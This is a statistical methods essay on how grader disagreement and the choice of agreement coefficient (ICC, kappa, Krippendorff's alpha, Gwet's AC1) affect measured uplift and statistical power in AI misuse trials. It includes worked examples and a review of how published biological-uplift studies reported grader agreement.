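# How grader disagreement affects measured uplift and statistical power in AI misuse studies

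## How graded scores decide the result of an uplift trial

A human uplift study measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task, compared with resources they already have, such as internet search. Developers and policymakers use these studies to judge, among other things, whether a large language model (LLM) could help someone plan a biological or cyber attack. Most are small randomized trials. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 uplift studies. Fifteen of the studies used randomization, seven examined misuse by an attacker, and the median sample was 110 participants.

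Participants in a misuse trial often hand in a written plan or protocol, which experts read and score because nobody will carry out a plan for a biological attack to see whether it works. Two experts may well give the same plan different scores, and their disagreement affects how large the uplift looks and whether the trial detects it at all.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported at most a mild uplift from GPT-4, with no statistically significant difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone. The two studies differ in models, tasks and participants, so the contrast between their results is not evidence about grading. But to interpret a null result, a reader needs to know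 how much real uplift the grading could have hidden.

### From randomization to a difference in means

Researchers first randomly assign participants to groups, called arms. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for example, assigned novices in a one-to-one ratio to an LLM arm or an internet arm. Because the arms differ only by chance at the start, a later performance gap too large to be due to chance is evidence that AI access caused it.

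Each participant then works on the task and hands in a submission. In a well-run trial, staff remove anything that identifies the participant's arm, shuffle the submissions and give them to an expert grader to score. Researchers usually cannot blind participants, who will almost certainly notice whether they have a chatbot, but they can blind the graders. The practitioners who spoke to Paskov and colleagues considered this a partial remedy.

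The grader compares the submission with a rubric, a written set of criteria for awarding points. Even a detailed rubric requires judgment. Under OpenAI's accuracy rubric, a participant who missed a preliminary step got no points for the more advanced steps in that category. Under such a rule, two graders who disagree about one early step can give scores several points apart. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for benchmark tests of AI models, attributes disagreement to ambiguous instructions, borderline answers and the biases of individual graders. It adds that persistent disagreement may reflect real uncertainty in the field, which rewriting the rubric would not remove.

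Finally, the analysts average the scores in each arm and subtract one mean from the other to get the raw uplift in rubric points. OpenAI found mean accuracy gains of 0.88 points for biology experts and 0.25 for students on a 10-point scale. Whether 0.88 points is a lot depends on how widely scores vary within each arm, and graders cause some of that variation.

### A model of a single score

Suppose grader j scores submission i. The score is a sum of four terms:

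Xᵢⱼ = μ + tᵢ + sⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the mean for the submission's arm, and tᵢ is the true difference between this submission and that mean. The term sⱼ is the grader's severity, a constant tendency to score higher or lower than other graders, and is negative for a harsh grader. The residual disagreement, eᵢⱼ, covers everything else, such as this grader's particular reaction to this submission, a misread sentence, or a lapse of attention.

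Suppose a submission is one point better than its arm's mean of 6. If the grader generally scores half a point too low but gives this plan an extra point because they happen to like it, the recorded score is 6 + 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 7.5.

The last three terms each average zero and are modeled as independent of one another. Their variances are σₜ² for true differences, σₛ² for severity and σₑ² for residual disagreement. A variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation (SD), is in rubric points.

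A submission's true score, μ + tᵢ, is the average score it would get from an unlimited number of comparable graders. In the example, it was 7. The idea comes from classical test theory. *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* explains that, in this theory, an observed score is a true score plus an error, and the true score is the expected value over repeated, independent measurements. Classical test theory puts all error into one term. *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* explains that generalizability theory extends it by dividing the error by source. Severity has its own term here because graders are one of those sources.

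The "true" score reflects only how an unlimited panel of experts would rate a plan, so a plan that fails in the laboratory still has a high true score if the panel would overrate it.

### Reliability, effect size and power

Reliability, R, is the share of the variance in observed scores, within an arm, that comes from true differences between submissions. For one score per submission, with graders drawn at random for each, it is

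R = σₜ² / (σₜ² + σₛ² + σₑ²)

R ranges from 0, where the scores carry no information about which submission is better, to 1, where the scores differ only because the submissions do. If one grader scores everything, or every grader scores every submission (a crossed design), severity shifts all the scores by the same amount, so it adds nothing to their spread and σₛ² drops out of the formula. R is restricted to one arm because pooling the arms would count the uplift itself as a difference between submissions, giving a higher reliability than the one that applies when comparing the arms.

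The standardized effect size, d, expresses uplift relative to scatter. It is the difference between the arms' means divided by the SD within arms:

d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / SD

where μ₁ is the AI arm's mean and μ₀ the control arm's. The true d has σₜ, the SD of true scores, in the denominator. An analyst who has only graded scores must divide by their SD, which includes the graders' noise and is therefore larger. The resulting loss goes by the name of attenuation.

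The same noise makes the raw difference less certain. The standard error describes how far the observed difference would typically stray from the real one if researchers repeated the trial with new participants and graders. With n submissions in each arm, one score for each and no dependence between scores, it is

SE = √(2(σₜ² + σₛ² + σₑ²) / n)

Random grading noise widens the range of gaps between the arms that a single trial might produce, but it does not change the expected gap.

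To test for uplift, analysts divide the observed difference by its standard error and then compute a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if AI access had no effect. A result is conventionally called statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which in a two-sided test requires a difference of roughly two standard errors. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI. Neither threshold measures how important an effect is, but *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found widespread misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training, including the belief that a significant effect must be large.

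Power is the probability that a trial yields a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. It rises with the number of submissions and with the observed d, so noisy grading lowers power by reducing d. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts the power of a trial with 30 participants per arm and an effect of d = 0.4 at less than 20%. That figure is correct at the 0.005 significance threshold, where a two-sided test has about 10% power. At 0.05, the same trial has about 33% power and would still miss the effect about two times in three. Any statement of power should therefore include the significance threshold.

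OpenAI wanted its evaluation to act as a tripwire for biological risk, and observed that much of statistical practice guards against false positives, whereas here a false negative may do far more harm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) questions this focus on statistical power. Drawing on a trial run of its own protocol, it argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe how AI changes what people do, since regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes or no from them. That is a fair reason to collect more than scores, but grader noise still affects any comparison of two arms on graded work, because it is present in the mean scores whether or not a significance test follows.

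### Random disagreement, severity and shared error

Residual disagreement is the least harmful kind of grading error because it raises some scores and lowers others regardless of trial arm. It shrinks as researchers average over more graders or submissions.

How a grader's severity affects measured uplift depends on which submissions they grade. In a crossed design, severity cancels from the difference between arms because a harsh grader lowers both by the same amount. If each submission goes to a grader at random, severity adds noise, and the simple standard error above is no longer exact because scores from the same grader are correlated. Severity biases the result when graders are split unevenly between arms. For example, if a grader who is one point harsh scores the whole AI arm and an average grader scores the controls, a real uplift of one point will be measured as zero.

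Severity differences between graders vary widely in size. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, a study of lay people who rated creative answers, attributed 26.6% of the variance to raters on one family of tasks and 56.9% on another. Trained experts with a detailed rubric may well do better, but nobody should assume they will. Graders' scores can also correlate highly even when one grader is much more severe. As *Video feedback compared to treatment as usual in families* points out, if one rater always scores exactly 20 points above another, their correlation is 1.0. Some agreement coefficients count such a gap as disagreement, and others do not.

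A grader's severity may also change during grading. *Intraclass correlation* distinguishes rater biases from biases of the measurement procedure, such as learning or fatigue over a series of measurements. A grader who tires and becomes harsher by the fortieth plan has the second kind of bias. If the control submissions are graded first, this drift looks like a difference between arms. Shuffling the submissions from both arms together guards against this.

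Shared error is a different problem, because all the graders make the same mistake. For example, every expert on a panel might give too much credit to long, fluent answers, which LLMs readily produce. OpenAI noticed that participants with model access tended to write longer responses with more task-relevant details, and could not tell whether these participants scored higher on completeness because they had done more complete work or because they had written more of it down. Blinding does not prevent this error, since graders can reward length without knowing who had model access.

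No comparison between graders will expose the problem. Subtract one grader's score for a submission from another's:

Xᵢ₁ − Xᵢ₂ = (s₁ − s₂) + (eᵢ₁ − eᵢ₂)

The arm mean and the true difference cancel, as does any error common to both graders. Agreement statistics compare how much graders differ on the same submissions with how much the submissions differ from each other. If all the graders overrate long answers by the same amount, the excess is part of the true scores as defined above. It can raise the measured reliability, because variation in length is counted as variation in quality. If the AI arm writes longer answers, the excess also inflates the measured uplift, and adding graders who share the bias only makes the inflated estimate more precise.

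For this reason, the claim by McCaslin and colleagues that high agreement "supports" a test's validity needs qualification. Good measurement requires that graders would reproduce one another's judgments, so low agreement is a reason to doubt the scores. But high agreement doesn't show that the judgments are right.

Detecting errors that graders share requires a standard from outside the panel. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* tested raters on judging the lengths of bars. The experimenters had set those lengths, so they could count how often raters agreed on a wrong answer. Graders of misuse plans rarely have a comparable standard.

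### An example trial

In a hypothetical trial, graders score submissions on a 10-point scale. Each submission has one grader, and the graders make no shared error.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Control-arm mean | μ₀ | 5 |
| AI-arm mean | μ₁ | 6 |
| SD of true scores within each arm | σₜ | 1.5 |
| SD of residual disagreement | σₑ | 1.5 |
| SD of grader severity | σₛ | 0 |

Both variances are 1.5² = 2.25, so the reliability of a single grader's scores is 2.25 / (2.25 + 2.25) = 0.5. The true effect size is (6 − 5) / 1.5 = 0.67. When severity is zero, the formula for R reduces to the one that *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient* gives for the simplest rating model, which has only targets and residual error.

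A reliability of 0.5 is ordinary for expert or trained judgment of complex material. In *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, the coefficients for single ratings of essays ranged from 0.24 to 0.78, depending on the topic and the portion of the data. The trial of video feedback for families had a reliability of 0.461, with a residual variance of 139.7 and a rater variance of 23.0. Those figures imply a true variance of about 139, almost the same as the residual variance, so the reliability would have been 0.499 without the differences between raters. The least realistic entry in the table is the zero for severity, which is correct only if graders apply the same standard or the analysts have removed the differences between them.

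## Choosing and computing an agreement statistic

The example trial's variances were chosen to give a reliability of 0.5. A real research team has to estimate agreement from submissions scored by two or more graders, and it has many statistics to choose from. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, mention a comparison of 43 measures for unordered categories alone.

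Suppose graders A and B score the same eight submissions:

| Submission | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Grader B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

B puts the submissions in the same order as A and gives each of them one point more. In the model of a single score, the two graders differ in severity and have no residual disagreement. Yet common statistics put their agreement anywhere from below zero to perfect:

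| Statistic | Scores it suits | Graders | Value for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories, pass/fail | Two | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories, pass/fail | Two | −0.23 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | Ordered scales with even steps | Two | 0.75 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval form | Numerical scores | Any number, missing scores allowed | 0.73 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC, single grader | Numerical scores | Two or more, all scoring the same submissions | 0.77 |
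| Consistency ICC, single grader | Numerical scores | Two or more, all scoring the same submissions | 1.00 |

All these calculations assume that the graders followed the same instructions and worked independently. If they discuss a submission before recording their scores, their agreement no longer indicates how closely another panel would agree with them.

### Counting exact matches

Percent agreement, Pₒ, is the share of submissions to which both graders give the same score. A and B never match, so Pₒ = 0. If scores within one point of each other counted as matches, Pₒ would be 100%.

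Percent agreement also doesn't correct for chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of submissions at random will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them on average. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two observers sort ten items into two categories and agree on six, but the chance-corrected coefficient is only 0.095.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

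κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ = Σ A(c) × B(c)

Here A(c) is the share of submissions to which grader A gives score c, B(c) is the same share for grader B, and the sum runs over all the scores. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from two graders who keep their own habits but score without regard to the submission. A and B both use the scores 3, 4, 5 and 6, so

Pₑ = (2×1 + 2×2 + 2×2 + 1×2) / 64 = 0.1875

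κ = (0 − 0.1875) / (1 − 0.1875) = −0.23

The negative value is correct, since these graders match less often than they would by chance, but it poorly describes two experts who rank every plan identically. Ordinary kappa is meant for unordered categories and treats every mismatch as equally serious, so on a 10-point rubric it gives a one-point difference the same weight as a nine-point difference.

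### Taking the size of a disagreement into account

Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight. With quadratic weights, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap, and the formula becomes

κw = 1 − D / E

D is the average squared difference between the two graders' scores for the same submission. E is the average squared difference over all possible pairings of one of A's scores with one of B's. For the eight submissions, D = 1. E equals A's variance plus B's variance (each dividing by n, not n − 1) plus the squared gap between their means, which is 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4. The statistic is therefore 1 − D/E = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

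Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, recommend weighted kappa for ordinal scales (those with ordered categories). Their simulations showed that it needs a minimum of 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of categories. The example here uses eight submissions only to keep the arithmetic short.

Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

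Dₒ is the observed disagreement between scores for the same submission. Dₑ is the average disagreement across all pairs of scores in the data set, regardless of grader or submission. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. The nominal version records only whether two scores differ, the ordinal version uses the distance between ranks, and the interval version uses the squared difference in points. For A and B, Dₒ = 1 in the interval version. Their 16 scores form 120 pairs with an average squared difference of 3.73, so α = 1 − 1/3.73 = 0.73. The ordinal version gives 0.74 and the nominal version −0.18.

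Alpha's practical advantage is that it can handle incomplete data. If m graders score a submission, each ordered pair of their scores gets a weight of 1/(m − 1), so that every score counts once. A submission with a single score drops out because there is nothing to compare it with. In Krippendorff's example, four observers score 12 items, and 7 of the 48 possible scores are missing. For these data, alpha is 0.74 in the nominal version, 0.82 in the ordinal and 0.85 in the interval. A published alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know which version it is.

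### Intraclass correlations

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) estimates reliability directly, as a ratio of variances. *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) sets out six forms. The choice among them depends on whether the same graders scored every submission, whether differences in grader severity matter for the intended use, and whether the trial will analyze single scores or averages across graders.

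When k graders all score the same n submissions, an analysis of variance yields three quantities called mean squares:

- BMS, between submissions, is k times the variance of the submissions' average scores.
- JMS, between judges, is n times the variance of the graders' average scores.
- EMS, the residual, measures the scatter that remains after removing both sets of averages.

The mean squares give estimates of the variances in the model of a single score: σₜ² = (BMS − EMS)/k, σₛ² = (JMS − EMS)/n and σₑ² = EMS. The ICC has an absolute-agreement form, which counts differences in severity between graders as error, and a consistency form, which leaves them out.

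| Form of ICC | What it estimates | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement, single grader | σₜ² / (σₜ² + σₛ² + σₑ²) | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1)EMS + k(JMS − EMS)/n) |
| Absolute agreement, average of k | σₜ² / (σₜ² + (σₛ² + σₑ²)/k) | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (JMS − EMS)/n) |
| Consistency, single grader | σₜ² / (σₜ² + σₑ²) | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1)EMS) |
| Consistency, average of k | σₜ² / (σₜ² + σₑ²/k) | (BMS − EMS) / BMS |

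For graders A and B, BMS = 3.43, JMS = 4 and EMS = 0. The estimated variances are 1.71 for true differences, 0.5 for severity and zero for residual disagreement. The absolute-agreement ICC is 1.71/2.21 = 0.77 for a single grader and 0.87 for the average of the two. The consistency ICC is 1.00 in both cases.

These formulas assume that the submissions are a random sample and that the residual errors are independent with equal variance. Shrout and Fleiss also assume normal distributions, which their confidence intervals require. If the graders in the study are the only ones of interest, they add a condition for the consistency ICC for averages that no grader reacts differently from the others to particular submissions. This condition is unnecessary when the graders represent a larger pool, as they do in the definition of a true score.

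A third form, the one-way ICC, is for studies in which each submission has its own random set of graders. Severity and residual disagreement are then inseparable, and the formula uses WMS, the mean square of all the variation within submissions:

ICC(one-way) = (BMS − WMS) / (BMS + (k − 1)WMS)

Interval alpha is related to the one-way ICC. The software paper *krippendorffsalpha* derives interval alpha from a one-way analysis-of-variance model, and Hayes and Krippendorff equate its two-observer version with the original intraclass correlation of 1901. For graders A and B, the one-way ICC is 0.75 and interval alpha is 0.73. If the data consisted of ten copies of the same eight pairs of scores, both would be 0.72, while weighted kappa and the absolute-agreement ICC would both be 0.75. Much of the difference within each pair of statistics in the small data set therefore comes from small-sample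 corrections. The remaining difference, between 0.72 and 0.75, arises because the one-way model is wrong for data in which the same graders scored everything. Shrout and Fleiss warn that using it for such data underestimates reliability.

The forms can differ far more than this. In an example by Shrout and Fleiss, four judges rate six targets. The single-judge coefficients are 0.17 for the one-way form, 0.29 for absolute agreement and 0.71 for consistency. For the average of four judges, they are 0.44, 0.62 and 0.91. A paper could therefore correctly report an ICC of either 0.29 or 0.91 for the same data.

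The difference between single scores and averages follows the Spearman–Brown formula, in which R is the single-grader reliability:

Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Averaged ratings can be highly reliable even when individual graders agree poorly. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study of interpersonal warmth in which ratings averaged over 30 observers had a reliability of 0.90, while a single observer's ratings had a reliability below 0.30. The higher figure does not apply to a trial that will use only one grader's score per submission.

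According to the abstract of *Intraclass correlation coefficients* (2017), health researchers often give too little detail about the ICCs they report. An expert panel developed *COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies*, a checklist for research on measurement instruments. Its top rating for continuous scores requires an ICC whose stated model or formula matches the study's design. The checklist accepts Pearson or Spearman correlations for a lower rating if there is evidence that the measurements do not differ systematically.

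The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues is less specific. It calls for an appropriate statistic and gives Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the Spearman correlation as examples, without mentioning the ICC. The Spearman correlation between A and B is 1.00 and their kappa is −0.23, so a reader who saw only one of these numbers could think that A and B agree perfectly or that they agree less than expected by chance, depending on which it was.

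### Matching the coefficient to the grading design

A and B's one-point difference does not affect the comparison between arms in a crossed trial, where both graders score every submission. Suppose submissions 1, 2, 4 and 6 come from the control arm and the other four from the AI arm. The control and AI averages are 3.5 and 4.5 using A's scores, 4.5 and 5.5 using B's, and 4 and 5 using the mean of the two. The gap is one point and the SD within the arms is the same in all three cases, so the standardized effect and its significance test are also the same. The consistency ICC of 1.00 correctly indicates that grader disagreement adds no noise to this comparison. If each submission went to only one of the two graders at random, their difference in severity would add noise, which the absolute-agreement ICC of 0.77 reflects.

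Shrout and Fleiss point out that when one judge or one fixed set of judges does all the rating, severity cannot weaken a correlation between the ratings and another variable, so the consistency ICC is the right measure of how much unreliability weakens it. They side with Algina, who objected to Bartko's 1976 argument that only agreement counts as reliability. They apply the same reasoning to studies that compare groups. If each judge rates people from every group and the analysts compare the groups separately for each judge before pooling the differences, the judges' average levels cancel out. Those levels still affect the comparison if the analysts simply combine all the ratings.

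For trials, this leads to the following choices:

| How the trial grades and analyzes submissions | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Every grader scores every submission | Consistency ICC |
| Each grader scores submissions from both arms, and analysts compare the arms within each grader | Consistency ICC |
| Each submission goes to one grader at random, and analysts pool the scores | Absolute-agreement ICC, from a random subset that several graders score |
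| Each submission goes to its own random set of graders | One-way ICC or interval alpha |

If the trial averages several scores for each submission, the average form of the ICC applies.

Consistency is enough only when the outcome is a difference in means. If a submission needed 5 points to count as a success, A would pass three of the eight and B would pass five. A trial with a pass mark needs graders who agree on the level of the scores as well as their order. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) proposes separate measures of systematic and random disagreement, for use alongside alpha when the data are categorical.

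### Kappa when few submissions pass

Graders in misuse trials may also judge whether a plan passes or fails, and nearly all the plans may fail. Suppose two graders judge 50 submissions:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 1 | 1 |
| A fails | 2 | 46 |

The two graders agree on 47 of 50 submissions, or 94%. Grader A passes 4% of the submissions and grader B passes 6%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.04 × 0.06 + 0.96 × 0.94 = 0.905. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. Nominal alpha is also about 0.37.

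If passes had been common, the same three disagreements would have lowered kappa much less. With 23 shared passes and 24 shared fails, percent agreement is still 94%, but kappa is 0.88. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) treats this dependence on how common a category is as one of two paradoxes, and later papers such as *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* address the problem for pairs of raters.

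The other paradox is that a systematic difference in severity between graders can raise kappa. Suppose two graders share 15 passes and 15 fails and disagree on the remaining 20 submissions. If each is the lenient one in ten cases, kappa is 0.20. If A is the lenient one in all 20, kappa rises to 0.31, although they agree no more often. Nominal alpha is 0.21 in both cases. Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa because it estimates chance agreement from each grader's own pass rate, which allows this to happen.

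Gwet's AC1 is a rival to kappa that changes the estimate of chance agreement. *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) introduced it as a more stable alternative. It has the same outer form as kappa, but for two categories the chance term is

Pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average of the two graders' pass rates. In the 50-submission example, π is 0.05, Pₑ is 0.095 and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) = 0.93.

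Whether to trust kappa or AC1 depends on what counts as chance agreement. If 46 plans have obvious fatal flaws, two experts who fail them have made 46 correct judgments, and it seems wrong to attribute most of them to luck. Kappa does so because two graders who failed 94% and 96% of plans at random would both fail about 45 plans on average. AC1 deducts much less for chance agreement when one category dominates.

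But AC1 can also be high when graders cannot recognize a pass. Two graders who each pass 5% of submissions at random will agree about 90.5% of the time, which gives an AC1 of about 0.90 but an expected kappa of zero. AC1 therefore fails Hayes and Krippendorff's standard that a value of zero on any reliability coefficient should mean the scores bear no relation to the things scored. The same problem appears in the earlier example of 50 submissions if the one shared pass becomes a shared fail, so that the graders never agree on a pass. Kappa falls from 0.37 to −0.03, while AC1 rises from 0.93 to 0.94.

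This second argument matters more for an uplift trial, because the trial's result is a difference in pass rates and so depends on the graders' ability to tell which few plans pass. A and B gave five pass marks between them, and only one submission got a pass from both. Kappa reflects this weak agreement on passes, which AC1 obscures. But the kappa estimate is very imprecise, since it drops from 0.37 to −0.03 when one plan changes category. The four counts in the table are more informative than any single coefficient, and a reader can compute every coefficient from them.

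The same ratings can give very different values under different agreement statistics. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, an evaluation of AI tutors, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked two people whether they agreed with an automated judge's scores for 282 chats. On average the raters agreed with 78.9% of the scores, and the AC1 between the two raters was 0.580, reported as moderate. If both raters labeled every chat, those figures imply that they gave the same label about 72% of the time and that Cohen's kappa was between about 0.16 and 0.25, depending on how far their individual rates of agreement with the judge differed.

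### Coefficients for power calculations

Power depends on the SD of the observed scores, which equals σₜ/√R, where R is a ratio of variances. Only the ICC and its close relatives estimate R. Kappa and percent agreement can't be used in its place, since a kappa of −0.23 has no real square root and a percent agreement of zero would make the SD infinite. For graders A and B, the consistency ICC of 1.00 is the right estimate in a crossed trial, while the absolute-agreement ICC is right when each submission goes to a single grader at random.

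Quadratically weighted kappa and interval alpha are acceptable substitutes when grader severity counts as noise, because they approximate the absolute-agreement and one-way ICCs, respectively. Ordinary kappa is acceptable only when there are two categories, such as pass and fail. Quadratic weights change nothing in that case, so kappa nearly equals an absolute-agreement ICC computed on zeros and ones. In the 50-submission example, roughly 37% of the variance in pass marks comes from differences between submissions that both graders recognize. AC1 has no such interpretation, and entering its value of 0.93 in a power formula would greatly overstate the trial's sensitivity.

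Even a correctly chosen ICC can mislead if it is computed on the wrong set of submissions. The ICC depends on grader noise relative to the spread of true scores, so it changes with the spread even when grader noise stays the same. In the example trial, true scores have an SD of 1.5 points and R is 0.50. With the same graders, R would be 0.20 among plans of very similar quality (SD 0.75) and 0.80 among plans of very mixed quality (SD 3).

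Pooling the trial's arms widens the spread in this way. If the arms are equal in size, a gap of G points between their true means adds G²/4 to the variance of true scores. The one-point uplift in the example trial raises the ICC only from 0.50 to 0.53, but a three-point uplift would raise it to 0.67. An analyst who used 0.67 instead of 0.50 would underestimate how much the grading had weakened the standardized effect.

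Researchers may also have graders score answers written entirely by a model, mixed in with the participants' work. These answers can be a useful comparison, but they should be excluded from the trial's ICC. Suppose they make up a fifth of the sample, vary as much as the participants' submissions and are three points better on average. Adding them to a single arm of the example trial increases the variance of true scores from 2.25 to 3.69 and the ICC from 0.50 to 0.62, even though the grading is the same. A pilot that uses a few hand-picked plans, from hopeless to excellent, inflates the ICC in the same way.

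Hayes and Krippendorff's general rule is to test reliability on a random or nearly random sample of the data in question. For a trial, this means taking submissions at random from each arm, calculating the mean squares separately within each arm, and then pooling them, weighted by their degrees of freedom. An ICC from a small sample will still be uncertain. *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (McGraw and Wong, 1996) covers inference for the various forms of the ICC.

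### Verbal labels

Many papers describe a coefficient with a word such as "moderate" or "substantial", but they don't use these words consistently. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) treats kappa values above 0.6 as high agreement, whereas Hayes and Krippendorff call an alpha of 0.76 "modest". Their 0.76 came from five observers rating newspaper articles on a four-step scale, and treating the same ratings as unordered categories gave an alpha of only 0.48. McCaslin and colleagues' sample text for developers describes an alpha of 0.81 as high without saying which version of alpha it is.

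Labelling agreement by the number alone ignores which statistic was used, how widely the sample varies and how the scores will be used. An AC1 of 0.90 can come from passes assigned at random, and an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.77 can come from two graders whose disagreement has no effect on a crossed trial. Fixed cut-offs have the same weakness. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) examined how computational linguists apply the 0.8 cut-off, and noted that these linguists use their data completely differently from the content analysts of the 1970s, who correlated pairs of variables. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, a survey of the same field, Artstein and Poesio tie the required agreement to the purposes of the study. An uplift trial aims to detect a difference between arms, so whether a reliability of 0.5 is adequate depends on the number of submissions and the smallest uplift the trial must be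 able to detect.

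## Checking what published uplift studies report about agreement

To judge how much grading noise affected a published result, a reader needs to know the agreement coefficient, how many graders scored each submission, whether they worked independently, whether they knew which study arm the submission came from, and what they did when they disagreed.

Published uplift studies differ widely in what they report about grader agreement. OpenAI relied on one expert's scores, which a second expert confirmed. In the 2024 RAND report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest used a panel of eight. Zhang and colleagues took most of their tasks from benchmarks with fixed answers, which can be scored without expert judgment.

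| | OpenAI | Mouton and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 individuals | 15 teams of three | 57 individuals |
| Work scored | Five written answers from each person | One attack plan from each team | Answers to tasks from eight benchmarks |
| Who or what scored it | One expert, with checks by a second expert and an AI grader | Four biology and four security experts for 14 plans, two of each for one plan | Answer keys for the five benchmarks with selectable answers |
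| Independent second score | None described | Yes, before discussion | Unnecessary with a fixed key |
| Blinding of human graders | Yes | None described | Unnecessary with a fixed key |
| Handling of disagreement | None described | Discussion, then revised scores | Unnecessary with a fixed key |
| Agreement between graders | No coefficient | "General agreement", no coefficient | Not an issue with a fixed key |

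### One expert's score and a confirmation

OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students, and randomly assigned 25 from each group to use GPT-4 and the internet and the other 25 to use only the internet. Every participant attempted five tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote a separate rubric for each task. One of its experts, who had a PhD in virology and over a decade of experience in threat assessment, scored each answer from 1 to 10 on accuracy, completeness and innovation, giving about 1,500 scores in total. A second external expert then confirmed the scores, and OpenAI checked them again with a language model as an automated grader.

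Because one person scored everything, that grader's severity cancels out of the comparison between arms. OpenAI also didn't tell its human graders which arm each answer came from. After a few dozen answers, though, a grader might well have learned to recognize the AI arm by its longer answers or by the nonexistent sources that the experts' version of GPT-4 sometimes cited. Asking the graders to guess each answer's arm would have tested this.

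Having a second expert confirm the first expert's score is a sensible check for slips, but it cannot produce an agreement coefficient. That requires independent scores, and confirmation yields only one score and the second expert's acceptance of it. How often the second expert accepts depends on how large a difference they will let pass, as well as on how closely the two experts agree.

The same confirmation rate can occur at different reliabilities, depending on how large a gap between scores the second grader accepts. In the example trial, a single grader's reliability is 0.5 and the SD of residual disagreement is 1.5 points. If a second grader privately scores each submission, the gap between the two scores has an SD of √2 × 1.5 = 2.1 points. With normally distributed errors, a second grader who accepts any score within 3 points of their own will confirm 84% of them. Halving the SD of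 residual disagreement to 0.75 points raises the reliability to 0.8, but a second grader who accepts only gaps of up to 1.5 points will still confirm 84%.

The calculation also assumes that the second grader judges the answer before looking at the first score. A grader who sees a 7 before reading the answer may also give it a 7 when they would otherwise have given it a 5. This raises the confirmation rate even though the two experts' independent judgments are no closer.

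The automated grader could have supplied a second score for every answer, but a coefficient computed from those scores would measure agreement between an expert and a language model. Models can differ systematically from experts. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders recognize answers from their own model family and score them more favorably. This bias would be a problem in this trial because answers in the AI arm could contain GPT-4's text and OpenAI was checking them with its own grader.

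OpenAI calls its rubrics objective, and they awarded points for specific features of an answer. Detailed criteria probably reduce disagreement. To check whether they reduced it enough, OpenAI could have had the second expert score some answers without seeing the first expert's marks. Neither the text of its report nor the appendix gives an agreement coefficient.

### What OpenAI found

Accuracy rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test for each metric, task and cohort, then applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Five metrics (the three that the expert scored, plus time taken and self-rated difficulty), five tasks and two cohorts make 50 tests. If OpenAI corrected for all of them at the usual 0.05 level, each test had to reach p < 0.001, and none did.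 Mann–Whitney tests, which use the ranks of the scores, and a comparison of how many answers scored at least 8 out of 10 led to the same conclusion.

OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction. The null result is therefore partly due to how many outcomes OpenAI examined, and the evidence on total accuracy was close enough to the threshold for grading noise to matter. Total accuracy is probably more reliable than accuracy on one task. If people who do well on one task tend to do well on the others, the true differences between them add up across the five tasks, while the grader's residual errors partly cancel.

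Innovation scores were all low and varied little between answers, so even careful graders would probably have a low ICC on this metric. A single coefficient for all three metrics would hide this.

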